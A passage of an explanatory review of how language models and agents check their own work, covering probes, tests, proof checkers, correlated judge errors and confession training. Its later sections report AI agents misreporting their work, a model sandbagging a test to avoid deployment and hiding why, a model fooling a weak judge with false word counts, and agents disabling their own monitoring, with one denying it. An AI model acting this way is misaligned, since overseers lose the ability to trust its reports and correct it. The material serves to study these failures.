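The 0.95 also overstates how well the probe recognizes a faulty solution. Much of it probably came from telling hard problems from easy ones. When Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem, the average scores differed by 0.55 standard deviations. That corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.65, assuming both sets of scores are normally distributed with equal variance.

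This would explain why the probe worked poorly for choosing between solutions to the same problem. Using it to select one of 12 attempts at each problem gave 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. For a small reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the probe's AUROC was 0.85, but its scores did not differ significantly between right and wrong attempts at the same problem. Only 14 problems were available for that comparison.

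Yuan and colleagues also tried to use the signal to repair the reasoning. Shifting the activations away from the error direction raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and asking the model for a revision lowered it by 3. Copying activations from a correct solution into a new attempt lowered accuracy or left it unchanged. They conclude that the signal reflects how well the computation is going but cannot redirect it.

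In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had more success with steering. They inserted an arithmetic error such as 3 + 4 = 6 into a model's reasoning and let the model continue. On school maths, three DeepSeek-R1 models reached a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but then gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases, without mentioning the error. They averaged the difference between the activations in these final answers and those in ordinary right answers. Adding this average difference to a model's activations made the model better at identifying mistakes, and subtracting it made the model worse.

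The two steering results may be compatible, because the experiments used different directions. One direction separated right solutions from wrong ones, and the other separated right answers reached despite an inserted error from ordinary right answers. The models in Phan and colleagues' study may also have sometimes ignored the faulty reasoning and solved the problem again. The same pattern appeared when the researchers hid the question, which suggests that this isn't the whole explanation.

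The models rarely recovered from errors they had made themselves. Phan and colleagues report a recovery rate of 1.9% or less, but this is a share of all questions, including those where the reasoning was right. On school maths, the four models they tested recovered from between about 5% and 11% of their wrong conclusions. That is still far below the rate for inserted errors, perhaps because an inserted error, unlike the model's own, conflicts with what the model would have written.

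### When a false belief looks like knowledge

If a model has firmly learned a false fact, its activations may look much the same as when it recalls a true one. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* by sorting factual errors by how they arose. In their example of an error from a strong association, a model says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. It has learned a real connection between Obama and Chicago but applied it to the wrong question. When a model knows almost nothing about a person, it may just guess a plausible city.

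To identify errors that came from an association, the researchers stopped the model from using the subject's name when it produced its answer, and measured how much its predictions changed. They attributed an error to an association if the change was larger than the average change for right answers. For Llama 3 8B, 1,406 of 8,787 errors met this criterion.

The best probe separated right answers from errors with an AUROC of 0.93 when the errors did not involve a strong association, and 0.69 when they came from one. Using the probability of the answer's words instead gave AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.49. After being trained to decline to answer, the model refused 82% of new questions that led to errors without a strong association, but only 33% of those that led to errors with one.

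In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a smaller difference when they sorted errors by whether they recurred. They counted an error as stable if the model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 extra samples. On science questions, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.92 for variable errors and 0.79 for stable ones. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.88 to 0.46, and that of asking the model whether its answer was true fell from 0.76 to 0.63. Adding activations from a second model improved the results.

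The probe still detected many stable errors, which seems to contradict the idea that a model's activations cannot reveal a false belief, but the probe has information the model lacks because its training labels come from an answer key. It could learn, for example, that this model is often wrong about old units of measurement, and then it might flag "a fathom is five feet" even if nothing in the model favoured six. When Tan and colleagues trained the probe on trivia and tested it on the science questions, its AUROC for stable errors fell to 0.73, while for variable errors it stayed at about 0.91. We would expect this pattern if the probe detected stable errors partly by learning where the model tends to be wrong.

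Stable errors may also become a larger share of the total as models improve. Tan and colleagues tested Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science questions and found that variable errors fell sharply with size, while stable errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. This supports part of Li's proposal, that the errors left in stronger models are harder to correct, though the models tested are well behind the current best.

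## Self-checks compared with outside checks

The probe in Tan and colleagues' study could flag some errors that the model repeated every time, because it was trained with an answer key. An outside check can find only errors that contradict the information it adds. In the harbour master's problem, a reference book would show that a fathom is six feet, not five, but it wouldn't reveal the forgotten gap for boats. Laying out the rope would expose all four errors, because there would be too much or too little rope, but it wouldn't show which step went wrong.

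### Running the code

Developers can check a program by running tests, which supply inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. In *Feedback Over Form* (2026), the small model Llama 3.2 3B solved about 77 of 164 programming problems on its first attempt, and 94 when it could revise its code after a run. Pairing two different models brought no further gain. Some of the improvement may come from having a second chance, though. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that small models did better when they wrote a new program without seeing the failed one, and that feedback from running the code made the smallest models perform worse.

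*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites two studies in which revising code without running it, or having a reviewing agent edit it, broke programs that already passed their tests.

Tests can catch any type of error that changes what a program does, but only in the cases they cover. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much they miss. The study used 11,041 patches (changes to existing software) that 30 coding agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. All of them had passed the developers' own tests. The researchers had language models write stricter tests, partly by inventing plausible but wrong patches and looking for inputs that would expose them. The new tests rejected 2,184 patches (19.8%), and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

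In one case, a program had to convert a password to text before passing it on. The original test used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a patch that changes one function but omits the matching change to another function that depends on it. The patch passes every test because no test uses the second function. Both errors are omissions, and a test can detect an omission only if its author thought of a case where the missing part matters.

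Stricter tests can also be wrong. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 problems and found that new tests for 53 of them required particular features of the developers' own fix. They revised or removed those tests before counting the rejections, but the 19.8% figure still depends on the remaining tests being fair.

Tests can't reveal a misunderstood request if their author misunderstood it in the same way, which is a particular risk when one model writes both the program and the tests. Running the tests shows what the program does, but the expected results still come from the model. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a review, describes model-written tests as noisy and tied to the wrong code written alongside them. Such tests can also reject correct code, as in an example from *ExeCRE* (2026) where a correct program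 failed tests derived from another, unreliable program. False alarms like this can be harmful. In a study that *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* cites, agents spoiled correct work after being told it was faulty.

### Calculators and checks during reasoning

A calculator can correct a model's arithmetic, but it can't correct a mistake about what to calculate. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025), models predicted the output of programs by working through them in writing. When the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 the correct values for its faulty calculations, its computation errors fell from 82 to 36. Some of the answers that were still wrong also contained errors about loops or branches, or built on earlier mistakes, and the model sometimes made new errors even when it had the correct value.

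A calculator can catch a smaller share of errors on harder problems. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) analysed a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. Calculation errors were frequent with both three and four numbers, but planning errors, which a calculator can't catch, were much more common with four.

*From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) tested seven models with and without a tool for running code on 1,000 competition problems, chosen because code would help but not be enough. The tool raised average accuracy from 37.8% to 43.3%. In solutions with the right final answer, it made arithmetic errors less common but errors of logic and assumption more common, such as treating a computer check of many cases as a proof. The evidence that tools weaken reasoning is modest, because GPT-5, which served as the judge, rated the solutions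 written without the tool as better in only 52.4% of comparisons.

A model has to decide when to use a calculator, and it may not suspect the step that needs checking. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, published in November, removed that decision by checking equations automatically while the model writes:

1. A program scans the text for completed equations, and skips definitions and conditions that the model still has to solve.
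2. A computer algebra system substitutes numbers for any symbols and compares the two sides.
3. If the sides differ, the program interrupts the model, deletes anything written after the faulty step, and adds a note that the line is wrong, with the two values.
4. The model continues from there. The program intervenes at most three times per problem.

The researchers ran three open models five times on each of 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems. Each check takes about 22 to 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and the models wrote only 6% to 7% more text.

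| Model | Accuracy without checks | Accuracy with checks | Answers interrupted | Gain among flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53% | 10.2 points |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 42% | 6.4 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 22% | 6.0 points |

The checker found a false equation in 22% to 72% of the wrong answers given without it, depending on the model. When the models retried with the checker on, 21% to 51% of these flagged answers became right. That recovery rate overstates the benefit because some answers would have become right on a second attempt even without the checker, so the gain among flagged answers is a better measure.

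The checker also flagged many correct answers. It flagged at least 53% of Qwen3 30B's answers but no more than 72% of the wrong ones, so it must have flagged at least two-fifths of the correct ones. Some of these flags may have marked real errors that the model later corrected. Others may have been false alarms, since an equation can fail in general and still hold under the conditions of the problem.

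About 82% of the improvement for Qwen3 30B came from problems that it solved on one, two or three of four other attempts. The checks therefore helped mainly with variable errors, and much less with problems that the model always got wrong.

The checker tests each equation on its own, without reference to the problem or the earlier steps, so it can't detect misreadings, wrong strategies or false premises. It would miss all four of the errors in the harbour master's problem. The arithmetic is still correct if the model uses the area method, takes a fathom as five feet or forgets the gap. It is also correct if the model copies 216 as 261, because 36 × 6 = 216 and 261 × 5 = 1,305 are both true. The checker would catch 36 × 6 = 261. In Bertolazzi and colleagues' study, small models approved errors of that sort if the rest of the answer repeated them, but they were much better at noticing mismatched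 numbers, so the two kinds of check complement each other.

### Proof checkers

Software for the proof language Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. This rules out slips and faulty inferences in the proof itself. But someone has to translate the original problem into Lean, and the software can't check whether the translation is faithful. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) defines a misformalization as a formal statement that does not capture the intended one. The cause may be a mistranslation, missing detail in the original, or an original that did not express what its author meant.

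*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example based on the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set has a maximum. One faulty version omits the condition that the set is not empty, which makes the statement false. Another reverses the order of two phrases, leaving only the claim that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as large. This is trivially true because each point can be paired with itself. Lean would accept a proof of this version, although it proves almost nothing. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found oversimplified statements in a standard set of test problems, and a model gets full credit for proving them.

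Translation is less reliable for incorrect steps, which are the ones the checker needs to catch. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates each step of a student's proof into Lean. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). A major cause was that Lean could not process some faulty steps as written, so the system revised the translation until Lean could, silently correcting the student's error.

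A proof checker can help find mistranslations of math problems into formal statements. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) used problems with only one right answer and looked for formal statements for which Lean accepted proofs of two different answers. Such a statement must be a mistranslation. Two language models had both judged 17 of the flagged statements faithful, but changed their verdicts when told that two answers had passed. They could then explain the error they had missed when reading the statement.

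### Sources and people

Looking something up is the most direct remedy for knowledge-based mistakes, but it does less for mistakes in applying the facts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4.1 scored up to 88.4% on a Polish legal qualifying exam when a search system supplied relevant texts. But the models' legal reasoning in written rulings was less than 40% accurate, and human judges said the work would be "disqualified outright". Sources also introduce errors. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues cite research in which mistakes in retrieved material carried over into the answers.

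People can explain what they meant by a request, which no reference work contains. If the harbour master wanted a double line of rope, only the harbour master could point out that a correct calculation for a single line is useless. People with enough knowledge can also question what a model takes for granted. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), agents working from a false definition could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong, and built workarounds for the definition. Human experts often had to rewrite the statement and have the agents redo everything that depended on it.

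A person without the relevant information may do little better than a model. In Biro and colleagues' study, for example, physicians checking AI-drafted messages missed most of the errors. With the right reference material, even non-experts can be reliable. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two researchers without specialized legal training graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions using the official answers and relevant documents, and their verdicts agreed closely with each other. A language model's verdicts matched theirs 88% of the time. The model accepted 3% of the wrong answers and rejected 15% of the right ones.

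### A second model

A second model costs less than a human checker and doesn't require tests or a formal language. In principle it can catch every type of error, because it may interpret the question differently, use another method or draw on different facts.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had open models judge solutions to nine kinds of task. They measured how much accuracy would rise if a system kept only the approved answers. The gain was smallest when models judged their own solutions, larger when they judged those of related models, and largest when they judged those of unrelated models. Judges accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions were more similar to their own. Gains were larger for maths and logic than for factual questions.

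Self-checking may also add little because the first solution can already include a check. Reasoning models in the Qwen3 family included remarks such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, which leaves less for a second check to find. When a strong model judges unrelated models, many of them are weaker, so their answers contain more errors that the judge would not have made.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tests other models on the same 150 injected errors as Song's *Cross-Context Review*. GPT-5.4, which also saw the original instructions, found 58% of factual errors and 53% of inconsistencies, while Claude Opus 4.6 in a new conversation found 48% and 37%. GPT-5.4 found 21% of missing functions and Claude found 19%, so changing the reviewer did little for this kind of omission.

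One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the mixed pair's lead over two reviews by GPT-5.4 was small enough to be due to chance, so the benefit may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song could not verify the records of Claude's reviews against raw output, which further weakens the comparison.

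A second model's accuracy also depends on the question it is asked. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) studied explanations of why a system had refused a request, and used an exact program to test whether following each explanation would get the request approved. When judge models were asked whether the reasons were correct, their answers barely predicted which explanations would work (AUROC of 0.56 to 0.62), because a true reason can still be incomplete advice. When asked directly whether the advice would work, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 and Qwen3.8 27B only 0.67, a difference that could be measured only with the exact program.

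### How often models make the same error

A second model adds little if it is wrong wherever the first one is. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and one with 71. On the smaller one, where each question has three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On the larger one, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

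The comparison with random choice overstates how closely the models' errors are linked, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract independent models too. But the reason for a shared error matters little for oversight, because a model that marks another's work by its own answers will still count the error as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated less accurate models for this reason.

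Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, allowed for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Their measure is:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. For two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions, the expected agreement is about 65%. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, κ is about 0.42. A κ of 0 would mean they agree no more often than independent models would. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to each option.

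Across 130 models, the more accurate ones were also more similar to comparable models from other developers. Question difficulty explained little of this. Judge models gave higher scores to models more like themselves, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. These models are now much weaker than the best, but research on newer judges suggests a similar pattern.

### What a panel of judges is worth

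Developers sometimes have several models vote, in the hope that their errors will cancel out. To see how much correlation reduces the benefit, suppose each of n judges has an error score of 1 when wrong and 0 when right, with variance v, and that every pair of scores has correlation r. The variance of their average is:

[nv + n(n − 1)rv] / n² = v[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

For m independent judges, the variance of the average would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

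m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a mean error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges (five open models with two prompts each). The effective number of independent judges is therefore 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1 / 0.21, or about 4.8.

The figure describes how much the judges' average error varies by chance. A panel with a high value can still be inaccurate, as results on the same 400 pairs of responses show.

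| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open-model judges | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% |
| Six leading commercial models and five open ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92% |

The three strongest judges were highly correlated, so a second or third opinion added little to the first, and together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. A vote among them was still far more accurate than a vote among the ten weaker judges, although ties, which counted as wrong, lowered the ten judges' result.

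Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an even lower ratio for nine judges from seven model families, which were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges on one set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. The answer key came from votes by 100 people, many of whom disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Ambiguity probably doesn't explain all of them, because the corresponding number of independent judges for human annotators was 5.8.

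Judges with very different designs can make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary language models with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. On the errors Jev was most confident about, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors were independent.

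### Reading activations instead of answers

Two models might give the same wrong answer for different reasons, in which case their activations could be a more independent source of evidence. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this in November with 15 open models, which judged the same true and false claims. The share of false claims that two models both accept is:

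shared error = p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and r is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation.

Pairs of models accepted the same false claim 13.3% of the time when the researchers used the models' answers, and 9.1% when they used probes on the models' activations. They set the thresholds so that both methods accepted equally many claims. Nearly all of the improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy. The rate expected if the two models erred independently fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the excess from correlated errors fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The correlation was 0.28 for the probes and 0.25 for the answers. The probes were trained on labelled claims, so part of their greater accuracy came from outside the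 models.

Disagreement between two probes revealed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but reduced shared error only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, shared error was slightly higher across families than within them.

Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72, each is wrong about one of the claims. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent, so this check can't detect the error.

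### Does a partly correlated checker still help?

*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) found that models typically did better when they chose among several of their own answers than when they gave only one. In Kohli's study, verdicts were right 90.9% of the time when all nine judges agreed, compared with 72.0% overall. If the judges had been independent, their unanimous verdicts would have been right almost every time.

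Suppose a model and a checker each get 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions wrong. The formula for shared error then gives the following results, which show what the benefit depends on.

| Error correlation | Model's errors exposed by disagreement | Right answers also flagged | Errors left among agreed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 of 100 | 90 | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 72 of 100 | 72 | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 45 of 100 | 45 | 6.0% |
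| 1 | 0 of 100 | 0 | 10.0% |

With a correlation of 0.5, agreement still lowers the error rate from 10% to 6%. But someone who assumes independence will expect 1.2%, and may stop looking for the other errors.

The benefit also depends on what happens after a disagreement. The model and the checker are equally accurate in this example, so half of the flagged answers are right. A system that always adopted the checker's answer would correct 45 errors and introduce 45 new ones. To gain accuracy, the system needs a way to settle disagreements, such as a test, a source or a person. Rao and Callison-Burch found that passing Jev's uncertain verdicts to another judge raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, because the second judge was mostly wrong on the same cases.

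A checker that is more similar to the model can be the better choice if it is wrong less often. If the model makes 100 errors, a checker that is wrong 30% of the time, with errors uncorrelated with the model's, would share 30 of them. One that is wrong 10% of the time, with a correlation of 0.2, would share only 28 and raise far fewer false alarms.

### Fixed questions and finished answers

Most of these correlations come from models that judged the same fixed material separately. Errors could be more or less correlated when one model reviews another's answer. The reviewer sees the other model's reasoning, which may contain a visible flaw or may lead the reviewer to the same wrong conclusion. If checking is easier than answering, a reviewer could also reject an error that it would have made itself. Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's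 output, but they did not test this.

Lu and colleagues tested models on each other's solutions and found that judges similar to the solver accept more wrong answers, which suggests that the problem extends to checks by other models. It may be small where the reviewer has good evidence. In Khullar and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 in a fresh context judged GPT-5's code equally well.

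The effective number of judges measures how much the judges' errors overlap with each other, not with the writer's, so it isn't enough to show whether they will catch the writer's errors. Ten judges could make different errors on most questions and still all treat a fathom as five feet instead of six. If the writer makes the same mistake, they will all approve its answer of $900 for the rope.

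## What is seen when agents check their own work

Most of the evidence so far comes from questions that a model can answer in one go. An agent, which is a model that works through a task using tools such as web search or a command line, may take hundreds of steps. The tools provide feedback that a model answering from memory doesn't get, such as an error message that can expose a mistake within seconds. But later steps build on earlier ones, so a single missed error can spoil the rest of the work.

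Suppose each step has a 1% chance of introducing an error that ruins the task. An agent that never corrects its errors will complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time. An agent that repairs four out of five will succeed about 82% of the time, and its chance of success won't fall to 37% until the task is 500 steps long.

Real agents may do worse, because their steps aren't independent. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, describes research in which coding agents deteriorated faster and faster as conversations grew longer. The agents reread files they had already processed and repeated commands that had failed. In another study the review cites, ten agents did not reliably benefit from making several attempts, because they couldn't reliably tell which attempt had solved the task.

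### Finding the step where an error begins

In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (June 2026), Wang, Feng and colleagues analysed 2,790 records of agents researching difficult questions. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each attempted 465 questions with two kinds of agent software. The researchers divided each record into steps with a single purpose, such as looking for one fact or comparing candidates. Two language models suggested which steps were errors, and two experts then read the whole record and confirmed, changed or added to the suggestions.

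A step counted as an error if the agent introduced, relied on or finalized a wrong or unsupported claim. Failed searches, tentative guesses and mistakes the agent recovered from did not count. By this standard, 97.3% of failed runs contained an error, but so did 36.9% of successful ones. The researchers sorted the errors into 18 types of fault in six families.

| Family | Typical faults |
|---|---|
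| Constraint handling | Misreading a condition in the question, relaxing it or forgetting to check it |
| Search and retrieval | Drifting from the goal, or searching among the wrong candidates |
| Evidence grounding | Misusing a source, or committing to a claim without support |
| Entity mapping | Confusing two people, or attaching a fact to the wrong one |
| Information processing | Misreading data or miscalculating |
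| Process control | Holding on to an early idea |

Gaps in the evidence were the most common fault, but runs with such gaps failed less often than runs in which the agent skipped a check, searched among the wrong candidates or held on to an early idea.

Errors made up 2.9% of search steps, compared with 60.5% of steps where the agent chose between candidates and 51.8% of steps where it wrote its final answer. Part of this difference comes from how errors were defined, since a search rarely commits the agent to a claim. Still, the figures suggest that a check is most useful just before an agent chooses a candidate or writes its final answer.

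To test whether models could find these errors, Wang and colleagues selected 1,000 runs that each contained at least one. The models read the question and the record of each run, then listed the steps they judged faulty. The table shows how often they identified the first faulty step.

| Model reading the record | All runs, single reading | All runs, claim audit | Hard runs, single reading | Hard runs, claim audit |
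|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.3% | 23.7% | 1.8% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.9% | 20.8% | 5.0% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.3% | 24.1% | 4.8% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.9% | 8.5% | 9.0% |

The runs had about 12 steps on average, so picking a step at random would find the first error at least 8% of the time. Models that read the record once did only slightly better. This may be partly due to the instructions, which specified a short list of errors and allowed an empty one, even though every run contained an error.

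In the claim audit, the researchers' own method, the model lists the claims the agent relied on, checks whether the record supports each one, and traces which later steps depended on unsupported claims. The audit helped much more than giving the job to general-purpose coding agents, which found the first error in 6% to 18% of runs. Listing the claims may help for the same reason that listing the facts in a transcript helped models find omissions in medical notes.

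*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) set a similar test a year earlier, using 148 records of agents doing web research or fixing software. Models had to identify both the type and the location of each of the 841 errors in the records. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but scored only 18% on the research records and 5% on the software ones. The software records were too long for three of the eight models to process.

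On *TRAIL*, nearly all the models scored zero at recognizing when an agent had lost track of earlier information or instructions, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.70 out of 1 at recognizing when an agent had drifted from its goal. Losing track in this way is a lapse, so the zero scores fit the other evidence that models have trouble with omissions, although some of *TRAIL*'s categories contain very few examples.

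Models newer than those tested in *TRAIL* also do poorly without a structured method. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1, the best model tested without such a method, was 18.15% accurate at diagnosing agent failures.

These tests are an imperfect guide to self-checking, because the models mostly read records of other models' work. An agent reviewing its own run might do worse, because self-attribution bias makes it more lenient, or better, because it can search again while the task is still under way.

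### From a wrong match to a wrong report

One of the runs that Wang and colleagues describe in detail shows how an early error can spread. The agent had to find the total points scored in a snooker match identified only by clues. These included how many breaks (unbroken runs of scoring) of various sizes each player made, when the loser turned professional, and the month the referee became an international referee. The right answer was 1,419.

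After trying several players and tournaments, the agent proposed the 2021 UK Championship final, in which Zhao Xintong beat Luca Brecel. It had not compared this match with all the clues, and the experts marked this step as the first error. The agent then looked up the scores and statistics. This was its best opportunity to check its own work, because the breaks in the match did not fit the question.

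Instead, the agent called the match a "strong candidate" and looked up when Zhao turned professional, although the question asked about the loser. It spent several steps on the referee but found no evidence for the right month. It then counted 2016, the year Zhao turned professional, as meeting the condition about the loser. The agent's final report gave the same incorrect match.

Checking each step on its own could have caught the confusion between winner and loser. Most models that read the record a single time flagged that step but missed the original choice of match. Correcting the player would not have been enough, because the agent would still have had the wrong match. It needed to test the match against every clue in the question. The operators in Woods's simulator study had the same difficulty when they kept to their first assessment of a situation.

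Feedback doesn't always lead an agent to correct its error either. In another run, an agent treated an incomplete description of a painting as a full list of the fruit in it. Later searches suggested the painting might also contain bananas. The agent concluded that there were none and that the question was probably mistaken, but bananas were part of the right answer.

An agent can also reach the right answer and misreport how it got there. In a third run, a helper agent reported that a historian had given seven talks on the siege of Leningrad, but the record showed no searches by the helper. The main agent adopted the claim and stated in its final report that it had verified every condition. Many models found no error in this record, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the correct final answer influenced their judgments.

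### What developers report about their agents

Developers have begun to measure how often agents misreport their work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the abilities and risks of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, includes a test of how honestly models summarize code. According to Digital Applied (2026), a firm that reviewed the report, Anthropic found that Fable 5's summaries were dishonest 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

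This is a large improvement in reporting, but it doesn't show that Fable 5 detects more errors. A model that never noticed a bug can honestly leave it out of its summary. The percentages also come from a single test, so they may not match how often the models' everyday summaries are dishonest.

Anthropic also studied failures during its own daily use of Mythos 5. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on the system card, reports that this part covered 886 real sessions and identified six recurring patterns of failure. Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. These are not failures of ability, because an agent that could recognize an error will still miss it if it doesn't look.

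Later system cards suggest that honesty does not improve steadily as models become more capable. In July, Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Opus 5 was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but made up facts slightly more often. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than its other recent models. It was more likely to follow instructions to say things it knew were false.

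Anthropic also monitored for violations, such as attempts to get around restrictions. It found them in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions for both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and concluded that the models were trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of their own. But a completion is a single response, and an agent may produce hundreds during a task. If a task takes 200 completions and violations are spread evenly, a rate of 0.01% would mean about 2% of tasks include one. The figure also leaves out any violations the monitoring missed.

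### Training a model to confess

A model that commits a violation may already have registered it, so the difficulty is getting the model to report it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a training method for this, which OpenAI tried on a version of GPT-5 Thinking:

1. The model answers the user as usual.
2. A system message asks for a confession. The model lists every explicit and implicit instruction, assesses whether its answer followed each one, and notes any doubts.
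3. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. This score has no effect on the reward for the answer, so the model loses nothing by admitting a violation.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that exact counts would be hard and that it should approximate. It then labelled each sentence with the required count, whether or not that count was correct. In its confession, it acknowledged that it had not followed the instruction.

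Across tests designed to induce misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all cases, including those with no violation. The share of violations it failed to confess therefore depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be about 9% if it broke them in half of cases, and 44% if it broke them in a tenth. The true share is probably closer to 9%, because the tests were meant to produce violations.

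OpenAI's result is much better than that of the study of idea development, in which five commercial models flagged none of the constraints they had broken. Either training or differences between the tests could explain this. OpenAI's tests were partly about deliberate shortcuts, while the models in the other study may not have noticed that they had broken anything.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of training more directly in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*. The model's confessions were mostly accurate even before training when it had behaved well. Training made it more likely, when it had misbehaved, to name the instruction it had broken rather than say it was unsure. The exception was a test in which a high score would stop the model from being deployed. The trained model often admitted submitting wrong answers, but not that it had done so to keep its score down.

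OpenAI also tested what happens when the judge is easy to fool, using a weak model that was bad at counting words to score both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to trick the judge with false word counts in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its failures. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is the easiest way to earn the reward for a confession, because a judge can more easily verify an admitted fault than search a whole answer for faults.

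Confession training helps much less with errors the model hasn't noticed. OpenAI reports that in almost all cases where the model failed to confess, the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realize it had made a mistake. A model that treats a fathom as five feet instead of six could check its answer against the harbour master's request, find that it had followed every instruction, and report no error.

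Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer honestly about the problems it is asked about without mentioning others. They also ask whether a model's confessions are more accurate for its own work than for another model's. If so, the model may be using information that an outside reader lacks.

### A false denial

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in October. In each, an agent considered whether to preserve a monitoring safeguard, then treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it. One of the agents removed the monitoring from a program, then told the user it had not. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), both incidents happened during internal coding tasks, and OpenAI did not class them as its most severe.

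OpenAI says the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pursues its task further than it should. This could explain why the agents weakened the monitoring, but it less clearly explains why one of them denied doing so.

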